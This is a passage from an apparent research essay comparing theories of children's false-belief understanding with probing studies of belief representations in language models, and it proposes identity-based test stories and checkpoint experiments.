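Low and Watts (2013), in *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot*, tested the identity case with 16 three-year-olds, 16 four-year-olds and 20 adults. In one version, participants learned from a film that a man prefers blue objects, then saw a toy dog that was blue on one side and red on the other. The dog moved from the left box to the right box with its blue side towards the man. Inside the right box, where only the participants could see it, it turned round several times. It then went back to the left box with its red side towards him.

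The man has reason to think there are two dogs and the blue one is still on the right, so he should reach into the right box, which is empty. An observer who tracks registration should expect him to reach to the left, where he last encountered the only dog. Low and Watts recorded where participants first looked in the 1.75 seconds after a signal that the man was about to reach, then asked them which box he would look in. The same participants also saw a film in which a ball moved while a woman had her back turned.

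| Correct responses | Age 3 | Age 4 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look, location | 94% | 100% | 90% |
| First look, identity | 6% | 6% | 25% |
| Spoken answer, location | 31% | 75% | 100% |
| Spoken answer, identity | 13% | 56% | 95% |

The adults provide the clearest evidence for two systems. In the identity test, 70% of them gave the right answer after first looking at the wrong box. The four-year-olds' results are less convincing. Low and Watts conclude that these children had no difficulty with the spoken question, but nine of the 16 (56%) answered it correctly, which is about what guessing between two boxes would produce.

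### Objections to the identity test

The two tests differ in more than the kind of belief involved. Cognition and Culture's *Do we use different tools to mindread a defendant and a goalkeeper?* points out that participants in the identity test also had to revise their own view of the dog's colour and then work out what this meant for the man. They had only 1.75 seconds to show this by where they looked, but as long as they liked to answer the question. The extra steps could explain why adults looked at the wrong box even if they have a single mindreading system.

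Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, reply with a later experiment in which participants saw both sides of the toy before it first moved. Adults still looked at the wrong box but answered correctly. This result makes late revision a poor explanation, although working out the man's mistake may take longer than a first look.

A study that measured helping rather than looking had a similar result. Fizke, Butterfill and Rakoczy presented it as a conference poster in 2013. As Low and colleagues describe it, an adult watched a toy rabbit go into a box. The toy was then turned into a carrot, either in front of him or while he was away, and he saw the carrot move to another box. He then struggled to open the first box. If he had missed the transformation, he presumably wanted the rabbit, so a toddler who understood this should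 have gone to the second box. Most toddlers opened the first box in both conditions. When only the toy's location changed, they did distinguish between an adult who had seen the move and one who had not. Toddlers had as long as they needed to help, so the short time for looking can't fully explain why they fail identity tasks.

Other researchers claim that infants can understand mistakes about identity. In *Which Penguin Is This?*, Scott and Baillargeon (2009) tested 18-month-olds with two toy penguins, one made in a single piece and one that came apart but looked identical when assembled. The infants seemed to expect an actor to mistake the assembled penguin for the one-piece penguin, and so to conclude that the hidden penguin was the one that came apart. Butterfill and Apperly reply that infants need only have attributed to the actor the thought that this is a one-piece penguin and that,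 since there is always one of each type, the two-piece penguin must be under the cover. This doesn't require anyone to confuse one individual with another. The reply seems logically right, but it also shows how narrow the signature limit is, since many everyday cases of taking one thing for another don't test it.

Low and colleagues also answer the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who holds that the adult evidence doesn't require two systems. He points out that in one experiment where adults were slow to report a belief, more time had passed since the cue to the belief than since the cue to reality. They may have inferred the belief automatically and then needed time to retrieve it from memory. Another study, with a shorter delay, seemed to support him. Low and colleagues object that the character in that study marked the wrong container just before the question, which could have prompted people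 to think about her belief. Westra's account of the standard task, which emphasises how children interpret the experimenter's question, also doesn't assume a second system.

In *Goal ascription in minimal mindreading*, Butterfill and Apperly respond to a commentary by Michael and Christensen by arguing that minimal mindreading, helped by general knowledge and executive functions, can support increasingly sophisticated behaviour. This protects the account from some counterexamples, but it also means that we can learn little from sophisticated behaviour about which system produced it. Most of the evidence for telling the systems apart therefore has to come from the identity cases.

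### The replication record

The account also depends on evidence that the early system exists in very young children, and that evidence has weakened. *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds* (Southgate, Senju and Csibra, 2007) reported that 25-month-olds looked in advance to where a mistaken actor would reach. According to *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, the data came from only 20 infants, ten in each condition.

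In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) failed to reproduce the finding with 48 two- to three-year-olds. They failed again in a preregistered replication with 78 children aged 25 months. In another false-belief task, described in *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, only seven of 22 infants looked first at the place that matched the actor's belief.

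The largest test so far comes from ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between many laboratories. It examined whether people's anticipatory looks differ depending on whether an agent knows where something is, which is a simpler question than whether people track false beliefs. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports that the looks of 703 adults differed between knowledge and ignorance. The looks of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not differ as predicted, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated an agent's actions from her goal. The researchers leave open whether toddlers lack the ability or the method failed to reveal it.

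This result is awkward for the two-systems account even though ManyBabies 2 did not test false beliefs, because an observer who tracks registrations should be able to tell an agent who has encountered an object in its present place from one who hasn't. The location film in Low and Watts's experiment was also based on the procedure of Southgate and colleagues. The 94% success rate of the 16 three-year-olds on that film therefore looks less secure than it did in 2013, and so does the contrast with the identity film, at least for children.

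Infants' looks are open to simpler explanations as well. Heyes reviewed more than 20 experiments in *False belief in infancy* and argued that low-level novelty could explain the results, because infants look longer at scenes that differ more from what they have just seen. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of ManyBabies projects and concludes that some findings replicate well and others don't, and that the methods have limitations that larger samples alone can't remove. The evidence for a lean system now seems better in adults than in infants, which is a problem for a theory that says this system develops first.

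### Three predictions for a training run

A language model could still develop in the order the account describes, whether or not infants do. The predictions for language models are extrapolations, since the work on minimal theory of mind concerns humans and other animals.

1. **The last-encountered location is decodable early.** A probe should be able to read from the activations where Sean last saw the book at checkpoints where the model still answers false-belief stories wrongly. The probe must be tested on stories where this place differs from the book's real location and from the place mentioned last, because plain facts about the story may be decodable early too.
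2. **Identity comes later than location.** For some part of training, the model should pass moved-object stories and fail identity stories of similar difficulty. Its errors should be of a particular kind, treating the character as if he knew that the two appearances belong to one object.
3. **The lean signal survives.** After the model has begun to answer identity stories correctly, a probe trained on last-encountered locations should still give the answer that registration implies. It should also be possible to disrupt this signal without doing comparable damage to the identity answers.

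The identity prediction is harder to apply to language models because it isn't clear whether a model's choice between "box" and "basket" is more like where a child looks or what a child says. Low and Watts expected children's spoken answers about location and identity to improve together, at around age four, and expected a gap only in where they looked. Theory-theory also implies that the spoken answers should improve together, as Rakoczy and colleagues found with a related task. A long period in which a model passed location stories but failed identity stories would favour lean tracking. If the model improved on both together, that would count against lean tracking as the source of its answers, but a probe could still detect a lean signal that the answers don't show.

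A probe alone can't show that lean tracking persists, because the model might no longer use the signal it detects. In Low and Watts's adults, information about registration apparently still guided where they looked. The equivalent evidence for a model would be a task whose outcome changes when researchers alter the signal.

The contrast between fast and effortful processing also does not carry over easily to language models. A standard model runs every token through the same layers, however hard the story is. The nearest equivalent may be to compare an immediate answer with one the model gives after writing out its reasoning, but the second answer also draws on that written reasoning as additional text.

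### Why moved-object stories cannot separate the systems

A model could get every Sean story right, in both knowledge states and with both cues, by tracking registration alone. A rise in its accuracy during training could therefore mean that either lean tracking or belief reasoning has emerged, and we can't tell which from the shape of the curve. Failure doesn't rule out lean tracking either, because on the two-systems account, three-year-olds track where Maxi last saw his chocolate and still give the wrong answer.

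Probes for the protagonist's beliefs have the same problem. In BigToM, a statement about the milk is true from Noor's perspective exactly when it matches the milk she last encountered in the pitcher. A model that tracked only registration would therefore have the combination of facts that a linear probe needs.

A story about an object's identity can distinguish between the two explanations without changing the scoring method. Suppose Sean watches a toy roll into the box with its blue side towards him. The toy turns round out of sight, then rolls into the basket with its red side towards him. He doesn't know that it has two colours, and he wants the blue toy. In the comparison version, he has examined the toy beforehand.

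| Story | Real location | Answer from registration | Answer from belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book moves while Sean is away | basket | box | box |
| Book moves while Sean watches | basket | basket | basket |
| Sean doesn't know the toy has two colours | basket | basket | box |
| Sean knows the toy has two colours | basket | basket | basket |

A model that tracks registrations and one that represents beliefs would answer differently only in the third story. The comparison version is still necessary, because a model that had only linked "blue" with "box" would answer "box" in both identity stories. Researchers would also need control questions that require following the same events but don't ask about belief, such as which colour Sean saw go into the box. Otherwise, late improvement on the identity stories might only mean that they are harder to follow. Newly invented characters would be safer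 than Lois Lane and Superman, because philosophers have used that pair so often for this purpose that the correct answer is probably in a model's training data.

No study seems to have compared location and identity beliefs in language models across sizes or checkpoints, although a limited search may have missed one. Rivière and colleagues list their stimulus set as a main limitation and note that many other variants of the false-belief task exist. Other researchers could run identity stories on the same OLMo 2 checkpoints.

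## Two rival views: hidden early competence and gradual learning from language

According to both the conceptual change and lean tracking views, a three-year-old gives the wrong answer about Maxi because she can't yet reason about his false belief. Some psychologists think that she can, but that the way she is questioned keeps her from showing it. Others think that she still lacks some of the language people use to talk about beliefs. Either view might fit a language model at least as well as a child, because a model's activations can carry information that its answers don't show, and because it learns only from text.

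### A concept that the question hides

Scott and Baillargeon (2017), in *Early False-Belief Understanding*, argue that infants already have the same understanding of false beliefs as adults and only become more efficient at using it. They count more than 30 published reports of infants and toddlers succeeding at tasks in which nobody asks them a direct question. Some of these tasks include the usual question but don't put it to the child. Two-and-a-half-year-olds fail when an experimenter asks them where Sally will look for her marble. But they apparently understand the words, because they look towards the right place when the experimenter asks the question as if thinking aloud, and they look longer when another adult is asked and answers wrongly.

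Psychologists who hold this view disagree about what goes wrong when the child has to answer. On Alan Leslie's account, as Scott and Baillargeon describe it, the child's mindreading system generates two beliefs Sally might have, one matching what Sally saw and one matching the facts. Because people's beliefs are usually true, a selection process picks the second by default unless the child inhibits it, and three-year-olds are poor at inhibition. On other accounts, the child misunderstands what the experimenter wants. She may take the question as a request to help Sally find the marble, or to show that she knows where it is herself. Scott and Baillargeon think the child has to do too much at once. She must keep Sally's belief in mind and suppress her own knowledge while interpreting the question and preparing an answer.

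Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016), in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task*, tested this last idea with a picture book. Emma finds an apple in one container, moves it to another and goes out to play. Her brother Ethan then takes it away, so the toddlers don't know where it is and have less knowledge to suppress. During the story, the experimenter asks easy questions such as "Where is Emma's ball?", with pictures of a ball and a frisbee to choose from. These give the toddlers practice in answering without revealing anything about Emma's belief. The experimenter then asks where Emma will look for her apple.

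| Practice questions | Where the apple ends up | Toddlers who chose the container where Emma left it |
|---|---|---|
| two, each with two pictures | taken away | 25 of 32 |
| two, each with one picture | taken away | 19 of 32 |
| one | taken away | 19 of 32 |
| none | taken away | 9 of 16 |
| two, each with two pictures | in the other container | 7 of 32 |

The contrast between the first and last rows is large. Toddlers who knew where the apple was mostly pointed there, even though they had received the same practice as the successful group. The evidence that practice matters is weaker. A difference as large as 25 versus 19 out of 32 would arise by chance nearly one time in five, although the effect was clearer among the younger half of the toddlers (13 versus 6 out of 16).

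Toddlers could also solve the task more easily, by ignoring Emma and pointing to the last container that held the apple. Setoh and colleagues didn't include a version in which Emma watches Ethan take the apple. In that version, toddlers who were following her belief should no longer favour that container. Jara-Ettinger, Rubio-Fernandez and Gibson (2017) also objected to the processing explanation in *Can processing demands explain toddlers’ performance in false-belief tasks?*, noting that toddlers usually do no better than chance on other tasks of this kind.

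Even so, the result is a problem for the theory of conceptual change. Wellman and colleagues had predicted from their meta-analysis that children would perform reliably above chance only from 40 months, even with three helpful changes to the task combined, but the toddlers in the first row averaged 32 months. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) report a similar result in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*. They tested 230 children aged three to six, and the younger ones were as likely to pass as the older ones when the children didn't have to set aside their own knowledge.

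### Replies from the first two views

Defenders of conceptual change can point to children who are unusually good at inhibition, such as Chinese preschoolers and bilingual children. If inhibition were the main obstacle, these children should pass ordinary false-belief tasks early, but they don't perform above chance. Scott and Baillargeon answer that inhibition is only one of several demands. This reply is consistent with their account but makes it hard to test, because they can attribute almost any failure to some demand unless researchers measure the demands separately.

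The two-systems account can explain most of the infant results by registration. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) add that in some of the tasks infants need only track whether someone knows or doesn't know, not what she falsely believes. But *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information* reports that infants adjusted their expectations about a mistaken agent when she was told something new. On the two-systems account, registration changes only through encounters, so hearing about the object shouldn't matter. If the finding holds up, either infants do more than track registrations or the definition of an encounter must be broadened to include conversation.

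This suggests a simpler story for testing language models than the one about the two-coloured toy. While Sean is in the kitchen, Anna moves the book from the box to the basket, and then she tells him where she put it. A model that tracks only registration, meaning where Sean last encountered the book, would still answer "box", while a model that tracks his belief would answer "basket". A control version in which Anna tells him about something else would show whether any mention of a conversation changes the answer.

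The evidence for early competence has the same replication problems as the evidence for lean tracking. In one study that Scott and Baillargeon cite, an agent hid two toys in two boxes and left, and an experimenter swapped them. When the agent came back, pointed to a box and asked for the toy in it, most 17-month-olds went to the other box, as if they knew which toy she meant. *Actions do not speak louder than words* reports a failure to reproduce this. Children between three and four and a half did worse on this task than on the standard questions, possibly because they had to resist going where she pointed. *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction* (Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues, 2022) reports mixed results with children aged two to four. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, which Baillargeon co-authored,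 toddlers' looks did not distinguish knowledge from ignorance as predicted.

### Hidden competence in a language model

Scott and Baillargeon don't discuss language models, so applying their early-competence view to a training run is an extrapolation. If the view held there, a probe could decode a character's belief at checkpoints where the model still answered with the real location. Zhu and colleagues found this combination in a finished model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, although registration could also explain their probe results.

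A little further training should then be enough to correct the model's answers, because the model would only have to learn to use what it already represents. But if researchers tune a model on false-belief stories and it improves, the tuning may have taught it to solve them. A better test, suggested by the practice questions about the ball, is to tune the model on questions about where things are, with no mistaken characters. A large improvement on false-belief stories after that would be good evidence of hidden competence. Researchers could also put a few location questions in the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

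The version without a known location can also be used with language models. In this version, Anna takes Sean's book out of the house instead of moving it to the basket. A model that represents Sean's belief but tends to answer with the real location should do much better on this story than on the original, while a model that doesn't represent his belief should improve little once the test controls for the book's last location. As with the apple, this test needs a matched version in which Sean watches Anna take the book.

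### Sentences that contain a false claim

In "Sean thinks the book is in the box", the words after "thinks" form a sentential complement, a clause that gives the content of what someone thinks or says. The whole sentence can be true even if that clause is false. Most other clauses don't allow this. For example, "Sean relaxed after he found the book" can't be true unless he found it.

Jill de Villiers has argued that children use this construction to represent false beliefs. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (de Villiers and de Villiers, 2025) suggests that children learn much of the construction from verbs of saying, because they can hear what someone said and check whether it was true. In the standard test, a woman says there is a bug in her cereal, but it is only a raisin, and the child has to report what she said, not what she believed. Three-year-olds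 typically report the facts instead.

That error resembles the one about Ellie's cup, which researchers have treated as a failure to understand belief. Perhaps children can't report a false claim until they can conceive of a false belief. De Villiers and Jennie Pyers expected that order in an earlier study that followed 28 children for a year, but the children mastered complements before they began to pass false-belief tasks.

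Meta-analyses support a role for language but are less clear about complements. In a 2007 meta-analysis by Milligan and colleagues, memory for complements had a stronger relation to false-belief performance than any other language measure, though fewer studies had measured it. Its effect size was 44%, compared with 27% for general language and 12% for receptive vocabulary. A later meta-analysis by Farrar and colleagues covered 18 studies that compared complements with general language, and ten favoured general language. Six of those ten studied children learning Cantonese or Korean, languages in which the verb itself can mark a belief as false.

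De Villiers and de Villiers (2025) measured vocabulary, grammar, complements, inhibition and false-belief reasoning in 258 children at the beginning and end of a preschool year. At the end of the year, complements were the best language predictor of false-belief scores, with a standardised coefficient of 0.31 against 0.20 for vocabulary. But among the measures taken at the start of the year, vocabulary better predicted end-of-year false-belief scores, at 0.26 against 0.14 for complements. The second comparison bears more directly on what drives development, and it favours language in general. Inhibition added little to either prediction, although most children had full marks on that test by the end of the year, which left little variation in inhibition to predict from.

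The strongest evidence against early competence comes from deaf children who learn spoken language late. In one study, they did as well as hearing children on executive function tasks and in deception games but worse on false-belief tasks, even when the tasks used hardly any language. Difficulty with the question does not explain this well. In Nicaragua, some of the first deaf people to use a new sign language had no way to express what a person thinks, and they failed a nonverbal false-belief test as adults, while signers who could express it passed.

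Training studies test more directly whether language contributes to false-belief understanding. In 2003 Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg trained preschoolers who had failed both false-belief and complement tests. Practice with complements improved their false-belief performance, but practice with relative clauses did not. *Training Syntax to Enhance Theory of Mind in Children with ASD* describes later work by Lohmann and Tomasello and by Shuliang and colleagues, in which complement training helped even when every reported statement was true. Showing children deceptive objects, such as a sponge that looks like a rock, without talking about them did not help, and training that combined complements with deceptive objects worked best. The failure of deceptive objects alone is awkward for the theory that children revise their ideas when they meet contrary evidence, since the sponge provides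 such evidence. The success of training with true statements is also awkward for de Villiers, who holds that complements matter because they can express something false.

Ordinary conversation about the mind may help in other ways, such as by drawing attention to disagreements. In a study of 91 Australian children, mothers' talk about mental states predicted belief understanding only through the children's own command of complements. But Cantonese-speaking children can pass false-belief tasks while doing badly on complement tests, so complements don't seem to be necessary in every language.

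### What counts as exposure for a model

This view connects more directly to language models than the other three do. Trott and colleagues use models to ask how much of human belief reasoning the statistics of language can explain. They found that, for all 41 of their models, a character's knowledge state still helped to predict people's answers after controlling for the model's log-odds. Knowledge state also affected people more than it affected any of the models. But people are more inclined to attribute a false belief when the final sentence says "thinks", and the size of that effect was within the models' range.

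These results suggest that language statistics explain part of what people do. They don't set an upper limit on how much language statistics can explain, because much stronger models exist than those in the sample. Models trained on more tokens did not do reliably better once the analysis controlled for model size. This is at most weak evidence against learning from exposure, because the analysis compared fully trained models from different families, which also differ in their training text and architecture.

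A bigger difficulty is that language models learn about stories only from text, so every view is compatible with improvement from more text. The useful predictions are about which text matters. If models learn to track false beliefs from complements, a model should complete "The woman said there was a" correctly in the story about the raisin before it passes false-belief stories. It should also pass earlier with the explicit cue, which is a complement, than with the implicit one. Scores should rise without a separate stage at which the model acquires a concept, although a sudden gain in grammar could still make them rise quickly. The best test would be to train two small models on the same amount of text, with passages that report false thoughts and statements removed from one model's training set.

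### Success by cues

The most deflationary version of the view that models learn gradually from text doesn't involve beliefs at all. A system may have learned only which words or scenes usually go with which outcome. Heyes attributes infants' looking behavior to novelty, and Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman propose that infants come to the laboratory with rules about how people behave in certain situations.

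Scott and Baillargeon reply with experiments in which infants should interpret the same scene differently depending on the context. In one, 17-month-olds saw a woman keep toys that rattled and throw away silent ones. While she was away, a thief took a rattling toy and left a silent one in its place. The infants' looking times suggested that they expected the thief to choose a substitute that looked the same. When the owner had always shaken her toys on returning, so that no substitute could fool her, the infants looked equally long at both choices. Novelty alone doesn't easily explain this difference, and a rule about behaviour would have to be very specific to explain it. But infants wouldn't need to understand every form of false belief to respond this way, since they could be reasoning about whether the owner will find out.

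The best-known evidence that language models rely on cues dates from 2023 and 2024. Tomer Ullman made small changes to stories that a version of GPT-3 had answered questions about correctly. In one, he made a bag with a misleading label transparent, so the character could see its contents, but the model still answered as if she believed the label. Shapira and colleagues also found that modest changes to familiar tests made models fail.

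Those failures don't describe recent models well. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on each of Ullman's changes, in case the originals had entered the training data. They tested reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. These models handled altered stories and prompts consistently better. De Haan and colleagues think the models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, rather than acquiring a new kind of theory of mind. This is close to the early competence view, which predicts that the base model already has the ability and later training makes it easier to express. The comparison was imperfect because Claude was the only model in which they could switch reasoning off completely.

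Children's performance on false-belief tasks can also be fragile, so fragility is not unique to systems that rely on cues. In Setoh and colleagues' experiments, the younger toddlers no longer succeeded when the practice questions showed one picture instead of two. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* (Pesch, Semenov and Carlson, 2020) discusses findings that four- and five-year-olds fail modified false-belief tasks and even some true-belief tasks. Psychologists have attributed these failures to gaps in the children's concept of belief, to how they interpret the test, and to the test's demands. The same three explanations could apply to a model that fails an altered story.

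The cue-based view is strongest where a particular word leads to errors regardless of the story. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that "thinks" pushed models towards the false-belief answer even when the character had seen the move. A general limit on processing wouldn't predict errors in that direction. Still, a model could respond to this cue and also represent beliefs, so the most informative stories are those where the cue and the character's belief lead to different answers.

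### The four views compared

The predictions in this table are extrapolations from theories about humans, except for the link between language exposure and belief reasoning. The cue-based version of the language view also predicts that gains will not carry over to stories that give the same facts in different words.

| View | What comes first? | How abrupt is the change? | Does the early capacity persist? | What should instruction tuning do? |
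|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual change | Desires and knowledge access, with reality-based errors about false beliefs | Fast or slow, but several belief tasks change together | No, a new theory replaces the old one | Little, unless it teaches about belief; then all belief tasks should improve |
| Lean tracking, then full belief reasoning | The place where a character last encountered an object | Unspecified, but location comes before identity | Yes, alongside the later system | Help with location stories more than with identity stories |
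| Early competence | A belief representation that answers don't yet show | Answers may jump while probe accuracy barely changes | Yes, as the same system, used more efficiently | Close much of the gap, even without training on belief stories |
| Learning from language | Reports of what people said, and stories with an explicit cue | Gradual, following exposure to the relevant sentences | There is no separate early capacity | Depend on how its text uses words such as "thinks" |

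## What probes find as models get larger

To work out what Noor believes about the milk, a reader has to know what happened to it and whether she saw it happen. If language models meet these requirements one at a time, probes should detect a story's facts in smaller models and a character's beliefs only in larger ones. Studies of fully trained models report this order. But the fact label is much easier for a probe to predict than the belief label, so the order may reflect that difference in difficulty more than how models come to represent minds.

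### The first belief probes

Zhu and colleagues began this line of work by training a separate probe on every attention head of two tuned seven-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat. In Mistral, probes could read the oracle's belief from many heads, and the best reached 97.8% accuracy on held-out stories. Few heads were informative about the protagonist's belief, and the best probe for it reached 78.3%. Both figures are averages over 100 random splits of the stories into training and test sets.

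The 78.3% should be compared with 75% rather than the 50% expected from guessing, because a linear probe could reach 75% even if the head had not combined the facts that determine Noor's belief. If the head separately recorded whether she saw the swap and whether the statement named almond milk, the probe could get three of the four cases right by answering "true" only when both were so. It would score 100% on true-belief stories and 50% on false-belief stories. The best head scored 80.7% on true-belief stories and 76.2% on false-belief stories, which doesn't look like this shortcut. Zhu and colleagues also used 75% as their baseline, though they don't give this reason, and their ten best heads all beat it after a correction for multiple tests. However, because all 100 divisions used the same stories, the narrow confidence interval, from 77.4% to 79.2%, is little evidence of how the probe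 would do on newly written ones.

Two of their other probes scored well but provide weaker evidence. One had to pick the right combination of protagonist label and oracle label out of four. It reached 79.0%, where guessing would give 25%, and did no worse than the best probe for the protagonist alone, even though it had to get both labels right. But each combination corresponds to one pairing of what Noor saw with what the statement says. A probe with a separate output for each combination can tell them apart even if the language model has stored the two facts separately. The other probe was a small neural network with a hidden layer of 256 units, which raised accuracy overall. A network of that kind can combine the facts itself, so its success doesn't show that the language model had combined them.

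Zhu and colleagues also checked whether their results held beyond BigToM by repeating the probing on ToMi, an older set of stories about people moving objects between containers. In one story, Evelyn leaves a cellar and Owen then moves a belt from a bathtub to an envelope. Probes could again predict the real state of affairs from most heads, and the protagonist's view from a few heads in the middle layers. In Mistral, the heads that did well on one set tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.86.

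They then traced which words of a BigToM story most affected the activations along the direction for "true for the protagonist and false for the oracle". These words described what the protagonist wants and first does, the event that changes the situation, and whether she notices it. A reader would need most of this information too, but it includes the phrase "does not see", which almost states the label.

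Both models were about the same size and already tuned, so the study could not show when such representations appear. Zhu and colleagues left the question of how these representations develop during training for later work.

### Twelve models from 70 million to 70 billion parameters

To study the effect of model size, Bortoletto and colleagues probed five Pythia base models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, three Llama-2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion, and four tuned versions of these models. For each model they trained one probe per layer on the activations at the final token, first with oracle labels and then with protagonist labels.

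The oracle probe, which tests for the facts, reached 95% accuracy even in Pythia-70M, a model with only six layers, and approached 100% in the larger models. The protagonist probe, which tests for the character's belief, reached only about 60% in Pythia-12B, a model about 170 times as large as Pythia-70M, and about 80% in Llama-2-13B. A linear probe could reach 75% even if the model didn't combine what the character saw with what the statement claims. Llama-2-13B's score is above that level, but Pythia-12B's is well below it, so we can't conclude that Pythia-12B combines the two.

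Bortoletto and colleagues took each model's best layer and fitted a curve of the form

$$\text{best accuracy} \approx \alpha + \beta \log N$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. On this curve, each doubling of size adds the same number of points. The fit was close for the base models of both families, with $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the curve accounts for) at 0.98 for Llama-2 and 0.96 for Pythia. But the Llama-2 curve has two adjustable constants and only three models to fit, so a good fit was likely for almost any steady rise. For the three tuned Llama-2 models a straight line fitted best. The rise with size is much better supported than its shape, and extrapolating it to larger models would be unwise.

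Using each model's best layer also favours large models a little. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers and Pythia-70M has six, and the highest of 80 noisy scores will usually overestimate the true score by more than the highest of six. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, which limits this effect, and it is unlikely to account for much of a 20-point difference.

### An easy label and a hard one

The contrast between 95% in a tiny model and 60% in a much larger one is less informative because the two labels are not equally hard to predict. In the BigToM stories that both studies used, the event always happens and always changes the state of the world, so the real state is the new one whether or not the character notices. An oracle probe only has to detect whether the statement describes the new state.

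The wording of the stories gives this away in several ways. In Noor's story, almond milk comes up once, in the sentence about the swap, while oat milk comes up three times and starts earlier. A model that merely registered which milk the text introduced last would have the oracle label. The statement alone may even be enough. Zhu and colleagues print a number of the stories on which Mistral's answers changed, and in most of these the event makes things worse:

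| Character | State before the event | State after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Ravi, a farmer | ripe mangoes on the branch | no ripe mangoes |
| Aniket, a marine biologist | healthy coral | damaged coral |
| Juan, a chef | ripe tomatoes | crushed tomatoes |
| Mei, a pearl diver | a pearl in the oyster | an empty oyster |
| Aiko, a florist | fresh flowers | wilted flowers |
| Isabela, a baker | powdered sugar in the bag | flour in the bag |

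Someone who had never read Aiko's story could guess that "the vase contains wilted flowers" is the true statement, because in this dataset the bad news is usually true. Isabela's flour and Noor's milk are exceptions. These stories are not a random sample of the 200 templates, so the cue may be stronger or weaker across the whole set. Researchers could measure it by training an oracle probe on the statements without the stories. If that probe also scored 95%, the result for Pythia-70M would not show whether the model follows a story.

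The ToMi results count against the bad-news cue as a complete explanation, because finding a belt in an envelope is no worse news than finding it in a bathtub. However, the real location is still the last one mentioned in the story about Evelyn. The ToMi probes also used models with seven billion parameters, so they don't explain the 95% in Pythia-70M.

None of these cues is enough to determine the protagonist label, which always depends on two facts. The studies therefore compared a label that may need only one cue with a label that needs two, and almost any system that learns from examples would get the first one right sooner.

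A fairer comparison would make the facts as hard to track as the belief. In half the stories, the coworker could swap the milk as before. In the other half, he could take out the almond milk, notice the customer's order and put it back. The text would then mention both milks in every story, and which statement was true would depend on how the event turned out. If small models still represented the facts and not the belief, this would be evidence that they can follow events before they can follow perspectives. BigToM's existing control stories, in which a musician starts to play, would not work because they never mention almond milk, so a model could reject the statement about it just because the word is new.

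Even a clean result of this kind would give little reason to prefer one developmental view over another, because theory-theory, lean tracking and early competence are all compatible with a model that records events before it represents beliefs.

### Training text and depth

Llama-2-13B and Pythia-12B are nearly the same size, yet their best protagonist probes differ by about 20 points, so parameter count can't explain the gap. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute it to training, since Llama-2 was trained on two trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. This is plausible, but the families also differ in their training text and design details, and the study can't separate these causes.

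Scores rose with size within both the Pythia and Llama-2 families. Since all the models in each family were trained on the same number of tokens, size has an effect of its own. But comparing models of different sizes doesn't show when belief representations appear during training. A small model that has finished training has run out of capacity, while a large model partway through training has spare capacity but hasn't seen enough text, so the two could fail in different ways.

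The results also show an order across layers, with oracle information generally appearing in the first layers of each model and protagonist information in the intermediate ones. Layers operate one after another each time a trained model reads a story, so their order shows which computations build on earlier ones. It does not show that the model learned to represent facts before beliefs, because training adjusts all the layers together. A computation in layer 20 could in principle become reliable before one in layer 3.

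The order of layers also differs between studies. In Mistral, the ten best heads for the protagonist's belief were all in layer 10, while the ten best for the oracle's were in layers 13 to 15. The two studies probed different parts of the network, single heads and the residual stream. The first layer where a probe does well can also be far from the layer where it does best.

In the early layers, protagonist probes also scored below 50%, which is worse than chance. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. When they trained the probes on Llama-2-7B-chat for fewer than ten iterations, accuracy returned to chance. Zhu and colleagues had the same problem and raised all such scores to 50%. Overfitting usually leads to chance performance on new examples, so something must have pushed these scores lower. The reason may be that nearly identical items have opposite labels. A probe that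 has memorised "oat milk" as true in one version of Noor's story will get the other version wrong if that version is in the test set. Part of the sharp rise in accuracy from the early to the middle layers is therefore only a return from below chance to chance.

Depth might matter apart from parameter count, because combining several facts may take several steps, and a six-layer model has room for only a few. Pythia-410M has 24 layers and Pythia-1B has only 16, so if depth were the main constraint, the smaller model should do at least as well. But all the Pythia scores are so low that any difference between these two would be hard to tell from noise.

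### Shuffled labels, fewer dimensions and altered prompts

In the shuffled-label test, accuracy fell to chance in models of every size. This is evidence against the explanation that probes do better on larger models only because those models have longer activation vectors, which give the probes more weights.

The test also requires selectivity, which means that probes must score clearly higher on real labels than on shuffled ones. The Llama-2 models generally met this requirement, but Bortoletto and colleagues acknowledge that Pythia's accuracy was too low to meet it. They conclude that belief representations improve with size in both families. The evidence is stronger for Llama-2, where it comes from three base models. For Pythia, it is doubtful that the probes found a belief representation at all.

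Bortoletto and colleagues also compressed the activations before training the probes. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 directions, and generally recovered most of the original accuracy with far fewer directions than the full vector has dimensions. A probe trained on 100 directions has about 100 weights instead of thousands, so it is much less able to memorise individual stories. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance with 100 and 1,000 directions.

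Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the belief information lies in a small part of the space of possible activations and that their probes capture structured representations. The first conclusion seems fair, but the second seems less certain because compact, prominent information can still come from a shallow cue, and shuffling the labels can't rule that out.

Changes to the prompt are more informative, because they leave the story's meaning alone while disturbing its surface. Bortoletto and colleagues tried four:

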